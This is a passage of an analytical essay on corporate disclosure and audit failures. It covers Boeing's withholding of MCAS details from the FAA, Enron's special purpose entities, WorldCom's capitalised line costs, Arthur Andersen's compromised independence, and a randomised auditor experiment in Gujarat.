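At about eight in the morning on 30 March 2016, Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the programme's general manager, approved the expansion of MCAS. At 11:16 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed an FAA official asking to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. He wrote that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the expansion, agreed. Congressional investigators could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

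On 17 January 2017 Boeing asked for another deletion, this time from the Aircraft Evaluation Group's report on training. According to the Department of Justice, Boeing wrote "Delete MCAS, recall we decided we weren't going to cover it" and gave the same reason as before. That July, a Boeing employee sent the final report to at least two large American airlines.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later defended the deletions by saying that manuals should contain only what pilots need. That principle is sensible, but Boeing employees had been discussing the cost of training since 2013. The expansion of MCAS had also weakened the reason Boeing had given the FAA for them, because the system was still supposed to act only near a stall but could now do so at much more ordinary speeds.

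The change was material because it undermined the reason for leaving MCAS out. Nobody can know whether the group would have required simulator training if it had known about the change, but it would have had good reason to reconsider the deletion.

### Did Boeing deceive the FAA, or did nobody have the whole picture?

In its 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that it had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group and obtained a training decision based on "incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS". The admission concerned two Boeing technical pilots (AIN, 2021), who learned about the expansion of MCAS in November 2016 and did not tell the group.

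In September 2020, Boeing's lawyers told Congress that the company had not hidden MCAS. They said employees had repeatedly identified it by name and called it new. Boeing also said it had told the FAA about the wider range of speeds and that agency staff had seen the expanded system in flight tests. The 2021 agreement supports part of this defence, stating that other employees told different FAA officials about the expansion.

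Much of the evidence does suggest that knowledge was scattered, with different people holding facts that were far more alarming together.

| Fact | Who knew | Who did not know |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | Boeing engineers, one of whom questioned it in December 2015 | Teal |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly | A test pilot and several engineers, by June 2016 | Teal |
| A slow reaction could be catastrophic | Engineers and at least four FAA representatives at Boeing | Teal, Leverkuhn and, apparently, the FAA |
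| MCAS could activate at low speeds | Teal, Leverkuhn and some FAA staff | The FAA official who agreed to remove it from the manual |

Teal approved MCAS without knowing the first three facts. He was responsible for the aircraft's design and certification, yet no engineers reported directly to him.

Some engineers were also wrong about MCAS. In June 2016 one asked what would happen if the sensor failed, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague thought not, but noted that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the stabiliser far out of position. Participants in a meeting on 22 June decided against a redesign to deal with sensor failures. Boeing later told the FAA that the reasoning was in an email but not in the formal certification records.

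The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through unconnected groups. The panel justifiably criticised Boeing for not briefing regulators adequately (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019) and the FAA for its "limited involvement" in oversight (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019).

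Deception and scattered knowledge are compatible explanations because they account for different omissions. Boeing admitted deceiving one FAA group about the expansion of MCAS. Scattered knowledge better explains why nobody considered the single sensor, repeated activation and slow pilot reactions together. But the 2013 plan made that failure more likely, because it gave FAA engineers less reason to examine MCAS and find those facts themselves.

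The agreed statement of facts may also be too narrow. Prosecutors and the company negotiated it, and families of the victims objected to a version with 55 facts. In the court filing *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts*, Ryan (2024) called it a "limited recitation" and proposed additions. Boeing had as much interest in a milder account as the families had in a harsher one.

A company that certifies its own work has a poor excuse when it says that its knowledge was scattered across teams. Boeing could have required one person to gather the facts from its teams, which the FAA could not do itself. But Boeing may not have broken any specific rule by withholding the pilot's slow reaction. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's draft review found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no "noncompliances". An omission can therefore be material even when no certification rule forbids it.

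### What Forkner's acquittal shows

In March 2022 a federal jury in Texas acquitted Forkner of wire fraud. Prosecutors had accused him of misleading the FAA about MCAS as part of a scheme to defraud Boeing's airline customers.

The case depended heavily on what Forkner knew by January 2017. In messages to a colleague in November 2016, he described MCAS "running rampant" in a simulator at low speed and said he had unknowingly lied to regulators. The colleague replied that nobody had told either of them. Prosecutors treated this exchange as the moment he learned about the expansion, which would make the January email deceptive. His lawyer said he had been describing a faulty simulator.

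If Forkner understood the messages as prosecutors claimed, he should have corrected what he had told the FAA. But the messages also suggest that his earlier statements were honest and that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed. Teal and Leverkuhn told congressional investigators that someone should have told his team about the expansion, but they weren't sure anyone had.

The verdict means that prosecutors did not prove the charges against Forkner beyond reasonable doubt, not that the FAA had the information it needed. A later Department of Justice filing confirms that Boeing faced a different charge, conspiracy to defraud the United States by interfering with the work of the Aircraft Evaluation Group. The jury did not decide whether Boeing was guilty of that charge.

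The acquittal still weakens the simplest account of the case, in which two dishonest pilots deceived the regulator. Boeing had good commercial reasons to accept that account and settle, and it did so before any jury had tested it. The jury that later heard the case against one of the pilots was not convinced. Blaming Forkner also leaves out the engineers and representatives who knew about the slow reaction, and that reaction probably mattered more to the aircraft's safety than anything he is known to have withheld.

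### The angle-of-attack disagreement alert

Several Boeing employees knew exactly what was wrong with the alert that was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, and they knew that airlines were unaware of the problem. Boeing's silence therefore cannot have been due to each employee knowing only part of the problem.

The fault began as an honest error. The alert was standard on every 737 MAX, but some airlines bought an optional dial that displayed the angle of attack. In 2015 the software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, fixed another problem in a way that made the alert work only on aircraft with the dial, fewer than 20% of the total. Boeing tested and accepted the software without noticing the mistake.

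Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017. Its internal review concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety, and Boeing postponed the repair until 2020. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed to the delay. In October an employee wrote that pilots should receive a bulletin to "let them know what they may be missing". Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it.

From then on, Boeing knew about the fault and did not disclose it. In August 2018 it gave Lion Air a manual that described and illustrated a working alert, although the alert did not work on the airline's aircraft. By the time of the Lion Air crash that October, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault, and it told the FAA only after the crash.

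Boeing's argument that the fault was not material has some support. An FAA review board agreed in February 2019 that the missing alert did not make the aircraft unsafe, and the alert required no particular action from pilots. But because the alert was part of the approved design, the fault was material to each aircraft's airworthiness certificate, even if it would not have changed the FAA's view of the design's safety.

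The alert might also have mattered on the Lion Air aircraft. The day before the crash, mechanics fitted a replacement sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees. The alert should have appeared once the sensors' readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew regained control after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit suggested cutting power to the stabiliser's motor.

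A working alert could have pointed the crew and mechanics to the sensor before the aircraft flew again. It might not have been enough, because the captain had already seen other warnings and left important details out of his maintenance report. But Boeing had decided that the alert was unimportant without consulting the airlines.

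## How Enron's and WorldCom's accounts misled

Enron and WorldCom both gave investors false accounts. Boeing left important facts about MCAS out of what it told the FAA, whereas Enron did mention its dealings with its finance chief's private partnerships. But *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) found Enron's disclosures obtuse and said they failed to convey what was really going on. WorldCom recorded some of its everyday costs as investments.

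### Breaking a rule and defeating its purpose

Accounts can break a rule, or they can comply with it and still mislead. We can tell which by asking whether an accountant who knew all the facts, but applied only the wording of the rule, would accept the entry. If she would reject it, the company has broken the rule. If she would have to accept it even though it gives investors a false picture, the company has followed the rule's wording but defeated its purpose.

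US courts do not treat compliance with accounting rules as a complete defence, though it may be evidence of good faith. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) cites a 1969 appeals court ruling that the "critical test" is whether the accounts as a whole fairly present the company's finances.

### Taking future profits early

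Under mark-to-market accounting, a company records an asset at its current value and counts any change in that value as a profit or loss. This works well for shares that trade every day. Enron also used this method for energy contracts that ran for many years, and often had to estimate their value because nobody traded anything similar.

Suppose Enron agrees to supply gas for ten years and expects to make $10 million a year. Discounted at 8% a year, those profits are worth about $67 million today. Enron records all $67 million in the year it signs, although it has received $10 million at most. If the forecast holds, the contract adds only about $5 million to the next year's profit, so Enron has to sign another large contract to match the first year's results. If the forecast is too high, Enron records the loss later.

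The method can be used honestly, and a careful estimate can tell investors more than waiting ten years would. But the company making the estimate wants it to be high, and outsiders can't easily check it.

Enron found other ways to record income early. In March 1998 it changed its agreement with JEDI, an investment partnership that it managed, so that 80% of its annual management fee became a "required payment". JEDI owed the same amount as before, but Enron immediately recorded $25.7 million of income for the years up to 2003. Powers and colleagues doubted that this was allowed, since Enron had probably not yet done the work.

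### The 3% rule and Chewco

Enron was growing quickly and needed money, but more debt on its balance sheet would have threatened its credit rating. It therefore used special purpose entities (SPEs) that could borrow on their own account. Normally a company must consolidate an entity it sponsors, which means adding the entity's assets and debts to its own. Enron could avoid this only if an SPE met two conditions:

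- **Outside capital:** independent investors had to supply at least 3% of the SPE's capital and keep that money at risk throughout the transaction. Money that somebody had guaranteed did not count.
- **Outside control:** the independent investors had to control the SPE.

The rule required an outside investor with money to lose, because such an investor has a reason to refuse a bad deal. SEC staff regarded 3% as a minimum, and some SPEs needed more.

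JEDI had met these standards because Enron shared control of it with CalPERS, the California state pension fund. In 1997 CalPERS sold its half for $383 million, and Enron needed a new partner to keep JEDI's debts off its balance sheet. Michael Kopper, who worked for Enron's finance chief Andrew Fastow, set up an SPE called Chewco to buy the stake. Enron's rules of conduct required the chairman's permission for this, and Powers and colleagues found no evidence that Kopper had it. Hart Energy reported that the accounting rules themselves did not bar employees from investing in an SPE that met the other tests.

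Chewco could not find any outside investors, so it raised the money as follows:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Loan from Barclays Bank, guaranteed by Enron | $240 million |
| Advance from JEDI itself | $132 million |
| "Equity" | $11.5 million |

The equity was just enough to reach 3%, but $11.4 million of it also came from Barclays. The paperwork let the bank call this money a loan while Enron called it an investment, which was not unusual at the time. Barclays then demanded a cash deposit of $6.6 million as security, which JEDI provided. That left at most $4.9 million at risk, or about 1.3% of Chewco's capital.

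Chewco therefore failed the 3% test, and Enron should have consolidated both Chewco and JEDI from 1997. Powers and colleagues could not establish whether the failure was due to carelessness or to someone putting personal interests first. Enron had every reason to meet the test, and the main participants refused to discuss what had happened. Several people who worked on the deal said they did not remember the deposit, while others said colleagues had discussed it openly.

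### A hedge backed by Enron's own shares

Under mark-to-market accounting, Enron also had to report losses when its investments fell in value. In 1998 it paid $10 million for shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet provider, and by May 1999 they were worth about $300 million. Enron had agreed not to sell them before the end of the year, but it wanted to protect the gain from a drop in the share price.

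A company would normally hedge such an investment by paying a bank or another outsider to cover any fall in its value. No outsider would do this for Rhythms at a reasonable price. Fastow instead created a partnership called LJM1, which he managed. An SPE belonging to LJM1 promised to buy Enron's Rhythms shares for $56 each if Enron wanted to sell. The SPE would have to pay mainly with Enron shares that Enron had supplied.

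In a simplified example, Enron owns an investment worth $100 million. It gives an SPE $60 million of its own shares, and an outsider adds $2 million, just over 3% of the total. The SPE promises to cover any fall in the investment's value, using the Enron shares first.

| | The investment halves | The investment and Enron's shares both halve |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the investment | $50 million | $50 million |
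| SPE's assets | $62 million | $32 million |
| SPE pays Enron | $50 million | $32 million |
| Loss in Enron's accounts | None | $18 million |
| Loss the outsider bears | None | $2 million |

When only the investment falls, Enron reports no loss, but it has covered the fall with its own shares. When Enron's shares fall too, the SPE runs out of money just when Enron needs it. In either case, an outsider bears at most $2 million of a $50 million loss, whereas a bank would have paid the full $50 million.

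The arrangement also got around the rule that a company generally may not count a rise in its own share price as income, because it hasn't earned that money from its business. Enron put its shares in an SPE and had the SPE pay it, which turned the shares' value into reported profit.

The Rhythms SPE did not even meet the 3% test. It started with $3.75 million in cash and Enron shares valued at $80 million, but its promise to Enron was a liability of $104 million, so its liabilities exceeded its assets by about $20 million. The head of Enron's research group told investigators that in early 2000 his analysts had estimated a 68% chance that the SPE would default.

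### The Raptors

In 2000 Enron repeated the idea on a much larger scale with four SPEs called the Raptors. LJM2, a bigger partnership also managed by Fastow, supplied their outside capital. It put $30 million into Raptor I, while Enron contributed shares and share contracts with a market value of about $537 million.

Raptor I's designers had an unwritten understanding that it would not hedge anything until LJM2 had received at least $41 million. To produce this money, Enron paid Raptor I $41 million for the right to sell it 7.2 million Enron shares at $57.50 each. The shares were trading at $68, so Enron was betting that its own share price would fall. Raptor I treated the payment as income and passed $41 million on to LJM2. LJM2's original $30 million was still at risk on paper, but LJM2 had in practice recovered it with a large profit, and Fastow told LJM2's investors so.

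LJM2 then had little reason to object to anything Enron wanted. In about mid-September 2000, the two sides agreed on a hedge for Enron's shares in Avici Systems, a technology company, but dated it 3 August, when Avici's shares had reached their highest price ever, $162.50. The price had since dropped to about $95, and the earlier date let Enron offset losses of nearly $75 million. Powers and colleagues found no direct evidence of why Enron had chosen that day, but this went beyond interpreting the 3% rule, because the parties agreed on the hedge after the price fell and dated it in the documents to before the fall.

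The Raptors depended on Enron's share price staying high, but in late 2000 the shares and the investments both began to lose value. By March 2001 Enron faced a loss of more than $500 million because two of the Raptors could not pay what they owed. Enron avoided reporting the loss by giving them contracts for more than $800 million of its own shares just before the quarter ended. The share price kept falling, and Enron closed the Raptors in September.

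From the third quarter of 2000 to the third quarter of 2001, the Raptors kept almost $1 billion of investment losses out of Enron's accounts. Enron reported $1.5 billion in profit before tax for that period, excluding the cost of closing the Raptors. Without the income from the Raptors, it would have reported $429 million.

### What Enron finally admitted

On 16 October 2001 Enron reported a third-quarter loss of $618 million, including an after-tax charge of $544 million related to its dealings with LJM2. It also announced that it was reducing shareholders' equity (its assets minus its debts) by $1.2 billion. About $1 billion of this corrected errors in how Enron had recorded the shares and share contracts it gave the Raptors.

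On 8 November Enron announced that it would restate its accounts to consolidate Chewco, JEDI and the Rhythms SPE. The annual changes were as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Net profit first reported | Reduction in profit | Debt added | Reduction in equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 | 258 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 | 391 |
| 1999 | 893 | 248 | 685 | 710 |
| 2000 | 979 | 99 | 628 | 754 |

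The debt and equity figures are year-end balances, so adding them up would count the same money more than once. Profits can be added across years, and the restatement cut the total by $508 million, or 19%. Enron used the Raptors to hide nearly twice that amount in little more than a year, although the Raptor figure is before tax.

Enron may have been in much worse condition than even its restated accounts showed. Batson (2003), in *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner*, noted that the bankrupt company's advisers had concluded it was already insolvent at the end of 1999, under the legal tests used to recover payments for creditors. Enron had reported a profit of $893 million for that year. The advisers had an interest in an early insolvency date, since it could help them recover more money.

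### WorldCom's line costs

WorldCom's method was much simpler. It paid other telecommunications companies to use their networks to reach customers not connected to its own, according to a Department of Justice indictment. These "line costs" made up about half of its expenses. They were ordinary running costs, so accounting rules required WorldCom to deduct them from profit immediately.

Because a company will use equipment for years, it records the equipment as an asset and deducts the cost gradually, which accountants call depreciation. If it treats a running cost the same way, it reports too much profit now and too little later.

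Suppose a company has annual revenue of $100 million, line costs of $50 million and other costs of $45 million. It wrongly records $8 million of one year's line costs as an asset that will last eight years.

| | Honest accounts, every year | False accounts, first year | False accounts, each of the next seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Line costs deducted | $50 million | $42 million | $50 million |
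| Other costs | $45 million | $45 million | $45 million |
| Depreciation | None | $1 million | $1 million |
| Profit | $5 million | $12 million | $4 million |

Both sets of accounts show a total profit of $40 million over the eight years, and the company pays out the same cash either way. But its profit appears to collapse in the second year unless it makes another false entry, which must be larger than the first to offset the depreciation the first one created.

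WorldCom had told investors that its line costs were steady at about 42% of revenue, when they typically exceeded 50%. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), in *Report of Investigation*, investigated the company as new members of its board. They found that in 1999 and 2000 it had reduced its reported line costs by about $3.3 billion by improperly drawing on accruals, which are sums set aside to pay expected bills. When there was little left to draw on, its finance chief, Scott Sullivan, ordered staff to record line costs as assets instead. This turned losses into profits before tax in three quarters:

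| Quarter | Line costs recorded as assets | Profit reported | Result without those entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2001 | $560 million | $159 million | Loss of $401 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2001 | $841 million | $401 million | Loss of $440 million |
| First quarter of 2002 | $818 million | $240 million | Loss of $578 million |

According to Beresford and colleagues, Sullivan's comments suggested that he planned to write off the false assets in a large restructuring charge later in 2002. Investors would then have mistaken the old line costs for restructuring expenses.

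The Congressional Research Service splits the $3.852 billion that WorldCom admitted in June 2002 into $3.055 billion for 2001 and $797 million for the first quarter of 2002. Investigators eventually found about $9.25 billion of improper entries from 1999 to early 2002, of which $7.3 billion reduced line costs and $958 million inflated revenue.

WorldCom, by then called MCI, later reported restated net losses of $48.9 billion for 2000 and $15.6 billion for 2001. Those losses greatly exceed the false entries and are a poor measure of the fraud, because the company also wrote off about $80 billion of the value it had claimed for its assets.

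### Which transactions broke the rules?

| Transaction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Chewco | Broke the 3% rule |
| Rhythms hedge | Broke the 3% rule |
| Raptor I | Reached 3% on paper but defeated the rule's purpose, and probably broke other rules |
| Enron's sales of assets to LJM1 and LJM2 in 1999 | Uncertain |
| WorldCom's line costs | Broke a basic rule on expenses |

Enron's sales to LJM1 and LJM2 may not have been genuine, but the evidence is incomplete. Near the end of two quarters in 1999, Enron sold the partnerships stakes in seven assets, and it later bought back five. The partnerships made a profit every time, even when an asset had apparently lost value. Powers and colleagues found some evidence that Enron had promised to protect them from loss in three of the deals. If it did, Enron probably broke accounting rules by recording those deals as sales. Some of the repurchases, however,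 may have had innocent explanations.

Raptor I is the hardest to classify. LJM2's $30 million was large enough to meet the 3% rule, but Enron's contribution had to lose $187 million before LJM2 lost anything. An outside investor would typically have had to bear the first losses. Accountants advising Powers and colleagues thought that using the Raptors to offset losses was improper. Batson, considering Enron's SPEs as a whole, concluded that Enron had combined them with six accounting techniques to manipulate its accounts, in violation of accepted accounting principles.

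WorldCom also used one-off items to reach its revenue targets, and Sullivan complained in a voicemail to the chief executive about "accounting fluff" in the figures. Some of those items may have been genuine revenue, but WorldCom told investors that it was growing strongly without revealing how much it relied on them.

### Did the 3% rule invite the abuse?

At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Financial Services' *The Enron Collapse* (2002), Representative Paul Kanjorski asked whether the rules had been inadequate or had loopholes. One common answer blames "bright-line" rules, which set an exact limit such as 3%, because a company can do just enough to meet the limit. Raptor I's designers could check that LJM2's money came to 3% without asking whether LJM2 still had much to lose. A broader principle might have required whichever company bore most of an SPE's risk to include the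 SPE in its accounts. Enron would then have had to include Raptor I, because it bore almost all of the risk.

However, Enron also broke the existing rules. Chewco had less than half the outside capital it needed, and the Rhythms SPE had more debt than assets. The rules also did not treat 3% as sufficient in every case. The 3% figure is even less relevant to WorldCom, which ignored a clear, well-established standard for recording line costs.

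Broad principles can also be hard to apply. One such principle required outsiders to control an SPE, but Powers and colleagues concluded after a detailed review that it gave no clear answer for LJM1 and LJM2. By contrast, when in 2001 Enron's staff found the papers about Chewco's cash deposit, the company and its auditor agreed within weeks that Chewco had failed the 3% test.

The complaint about bright-line rules therefore explains the Raptors fairly well, but not Chewco or WorldCom. Even for the Raptors, a principle would have helped only if somebody had been willing to enforce it, and Enron was already required to present its finances fairly. Notes from a May 2000 meeting of the board's finance committee suggest that its members were told Raptor I did not transfer economic risk. Powers and Troubh objected in their report that "a hedge that does not transfer economic risk is not a real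 hedge" (excerpted in Baird and Picker's course materials, *Enron*, 2002).

The board approved Raptor I the day after that meeting. Powers and Troubh thought the directors were entitled to rely on assurances that the accountants had checked it, but should have asked more questions. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the board had knowingly allowed high-risk accounting. The subcommittee's finding is more convincing on Raptor I, because even a director with no accounting training could have asked what purpose a hedge served if it left Enron with the risk.

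## Arthur Andersen and auditor independence

When Enron's directors approved the Raptor I deal, they believed that Arthur Andersen had checked it. The list of risks that the board's finance committee saw began with "accounting scrutiny". It included the reassurance that Enron's chief accounting officer and Andersen had reviewed the deal, according to extracts from the Powers report in Baird and Picker. But Enron had also paid Andersen to help design the Raptors, so the directors were relying on a firm that was reviewing its own advice.

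The SEC's rules require auditors to be independent in both fact and appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if it judges the accounts on the evidence, and in appearance if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant circumstances would expect it to. Nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, so regulators mostly restrict things they can see, such as fees, shareholdings and family ties. Ties like these don't always bias an auditor's opinion, and an auditor without them might still approve false accounts to avoid an argument.

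*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to audit AI systems, defines external oversight more strictly. The checker must not be directly employed by or contracted to the organisation it checks. No ordinary audit of a public company meets that standard, because the company hires and pays the auditor.

### Andersen's ties to Enron

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million. About $27 million of this was for consulting and $25 million for auditing, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Consulting fees had first exceeded auditing fees in 1999.

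Enron's fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm could have afforded to lose Enron. But David Duncan, the partner who ran the Enron account, depended largely on that one client for his position in the Houston office. According to Ferrell's *Arthur Andersen*, a teaching case from Auburn University, Andersen often promoted people who could win big accounts ahead of those who cared about audit quality.

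Andersen's advice to Enron created a more direct conflict of interest than the size of its fees did. It billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco transactions, on top of its regular audit fees. It billed about $1.3 million for work on the Raptors, advising Enron at every stage from their design to their closure. Andersen also recommended the method of recording Enron's shares that it later decided was wrong, and which Enron had to correct in October 2001. It could not have criticised these accounts earlier without admitting that it had sold Enron bad advice.

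Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron, in which a company checks its own records and procedures. Enron called the combination an "integrated audit". Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the board's audit committee for more than ten years, thought it a significant benefit that Andersen helped with the most complex transactions from the start. Michael Sutton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, called the integrated audit a "terrible idea". An auditor who sees a deal early can stop it before anybody signs, but only if the auditor is willing to object.

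Staff also moved from Andersen to Enron. Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer whose review was supposed to reassure the board about Raptor I, was a former Andersen accountant, and so was Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon. Companies have good reasons to hire people who already understand their accounts, but auditors may trust a former colleague's answers too readily, or avoid annoying a client they hope to work for.

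### What Andersen knew about the risks

Andersen's partners knew that Enron's accounting was risky. In February 1999, Duncan and three colleagues met Enron's audit committee in London and gave it a one-page table that rated several of the company's accounting practices as high risk. Duncan wrote on his own copy of the talking points, "Obviously, we are on board with all of these, but many push limits". Andersen's internal reviews for 1999 and 2000 put Enron in the "Maximum" risk category and listed "Form over substance transactions" among the reasons.

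On 5 February 2001, fourteen senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email that one of them sent the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, how much he was earning from LJM, and how much debt Enron was keeping off its balance sheet. They described its mark-to-market profits as "intelligent gambling". They also discussed the possibility of Enron's fees reaching $100 million a year. They decided to keep Enron because they thought Andersen had the right people and procedures to manage the risk. Later that month, Andersen issued a clean opinion on Enron's 2000 accounts.

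Every public company needs an auditor, and investors would have gained little if Andersen had quietly passed Enron to another firm. The partners' decision to keep a risky client was therefore defensible if it led to a tougher audit, but what happened next suggests that it did not.

Carl Bass was one of the experts who advised Andersen's audit teams on difficult accounting questions. According to Ferrell, he had raised concerns about Enron's use of derivatives and off-balance-sheet partnerships as early as 1999. In March 2001, Andersen removed him from his role overseeing the Enron audit at Enron's request. Joseph Berardino, the head of Andersen, had visited Enron's headquarters shortly before, although that does not establish that he agreed to the removal there. The removal is better evidence of lost independence than any of the fees, because Enron had influenced who would judge its accounts.

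Enron's directors told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that they had not known about Berardino's visit or Bass's removal, and that Andersen had never objected to a transaction in front of them. The directors had regularly given Andersen chances to speak without Enron's managers in the room. Jaedicke did not recall Duncan saying that Enron's practices pushed limits, and said Andersen usually expressed "comfort" when the audit committee asked about them. A lawyer for another Andersen partner at the London meeting said Duncan had told the committee that the practices pushed limits. Both accounts may be accurate, since an auditor can list the risks and still leave its client reassured.

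At the hearing, Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit that it was too close to management. He said no, and added, "They would not last very long if they did that."

### Andersen's defence

Andersen blamed Enron's managers and directors. In *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*, senior partner Andrews (2002) admitted one error of judgement over whether Enron should have consolidated a special-purpose entity (SPE), but said Enron had withheld critical information about other partnerships. He also said that Andersen had told the audit committee about every aspect of the audit, and that Enron's board had approved the SPEs and known the key issues.

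Berardino told Congress in December 2001 that Andersen had made an error on the Rhythms SPE and had lacked information about Chewco. The defence is reasonably good on Chewco, since Andersen said it had not known about the cash deposit that made Chewco fail the 3% test.

The defence is much weaker for the Raptors. Andersen may not have known everything about them, but it had advised on them throughout and knew that Fastow was on both sides of the deals. The Powers committee could not determine why Andersen had missed the failure of the controls meant to protect Enron from Fastow's conflict of interest. It said Andersen had refused to let its staff be interviewed. Andrews called that "completely false" and said Andersen had offered its people but the committee had been unwilling to cooperate.

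### Waste Management and WorldCom

Andersen had already given way to Waste Management, a rubbish collection company that overstated its profits by $1.4 billion during the 1990s. According to Ferrell's summary of the SEC's account, the company capped Andersen's audit fees but told the firm it could earn more through "special work". Andersen's auditors found the improper accounting and gave the company a list of corrections, which it refused to make. Andersen then allegedly agreed to let the company write off the accumulated errors over ten years and change its practices only in future, and went on giving the accounts clean opinions.

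Andersen could not claim ignorance of the errors at Waste Management, since its own auditors had found them. In June 2001 it settled with the SEC, paying $7 million and accepting an injunction against further violations. The SEC also sanctioned four of its partners. The settlement came four months after Andersen's last opinion on Enron's annual accounts, although Ferrell writes that Andersen later broke its promise with Enron. Andersen did ignore the warning of the Waste Management scandal itself, which had been public since the company restated its accounts in 1998.

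Andersen seems to have missed the fraud at WorldCom mainly because it checked too little. Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that its auditors knew the company was recording line costs as assets. Andersen rated WorldCom a high-risk client, yet its auditors tested few individual entries directly. They relied on the company's internal controls and looked for unexpected changes in the figures. WorldCom's managers had falsified the line costs to keep them a steady share of revenue, so the auditors saw no unusual change and asked no further questions.

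WorldCom also refused to let Andersen see its computerised general ledger, the central record of its accounts, where the false entries were. Andersen accepted the refusal and apparently did not complain to the audit committee. Andersen later said that WorldCom had not disclosed the irregularities and that its own audits had met the SEC's standards. The first claim is probably true, but an auditor is supposed to look for what the client does not disclose. WorldCom was Andersen's largest client, which may explain why the auditors did not insist on seeing the ledger. It does not explain why they chose such a weak test, and a completely independent auditor using the same test would also have missed the fraud.

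### Does dependence on the client cause bad audits?

These cases do not prove that fees corrupted Andersen's judgement. Every auditor of a public company depended on its clients for money, and most of those clients did not collapse. Andersen had once been known for strictness. When its clients were spreading the cost of computers over ten years, it decided that five was realistic and told them it would issue an adverse opinion unless they switched, although this reduced their profits.

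All of Andersen bore the risk of a ruined reputation, while Duncan's team got most of the benefit of keeping Enron happy. The firm collapsed in 2002, after prosecutors charged it over the shredding of Enron documents. The usual argument against worrying about fees is that a large auditor has far more to lose from a ruined reputation than from one departing client. That argument works better for a firm whose head office can overrule the partner closest to the client.

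Researchers have tried to settle the question by checking whether companies that buy more consulting from their auditors have worse accounts. Four well-known studies used data from around the time of Enron's collapse:

- **Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002)**, in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found that companies that spent relatively more on non-audit services were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts. They also had larger unexplained accruals, the part of profit that depends on managers' estimates and not on cash.
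- **Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003)**, in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, repeated the analysis with a different adjustment for company performance. They found no systematic evidence of compromised audits and concluded that the earlier result depended on the method.
- **DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002)**, in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, examined companies in financial distress. Auditors with higher non-audit fees were no less likely to warn that a client might fail.
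- **Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004)**, in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, found no consistent link between restatements and fees for designing information systems or for internal auditing. Companies that paid more for tax services had fewer restatements, while those that paid more for unspecified services had more.

The studies disagree partly because some measure unexplained accruals and others measure restatements. A large unexplained accrual may be an honest estimate, and a restatement happens only if somebody finds the error. A company with complicated operations may also buy more consulting and make more accounting mistakes, which would link consulting fees to bad accounts even if every auditor were honest.

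A more serious limit is that every company in all four studies paid its own auditor. The studies can test whether extra consulting fees do further harm, but they can't show what would happen if someone else chose and paid the auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this directly, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required its most polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. With the regulator's help, the researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups for two years. One group went on choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other group they changed the rules:

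- **Random assignment:** the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so a factory could not choose a lenient one.
- **Central payment:** the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- **Back-checks:** engineers from independent technical colleges visited some of the factories soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements.
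- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the ordinary system, the audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met a standard.

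Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the factories where the new rules applied and continued to understate pollution at the others. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors or from training auditors to use their instruments.

The factories with the new audits also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, or a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction, which makes sense because they faced the heaviest penalties once the regulator knew how much they polluted.

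This is much stronger evidence than the fee studies because the researchers randomly chose which factories got the new system. Its main limitation is that they changed several things at once, so we can't separate the effect of removing the client's control from the effects of the back-checks and the pay for accuracy. Auditors still paid by the factories might have become nearly as honest if they had expected someone to repeat their measurements.

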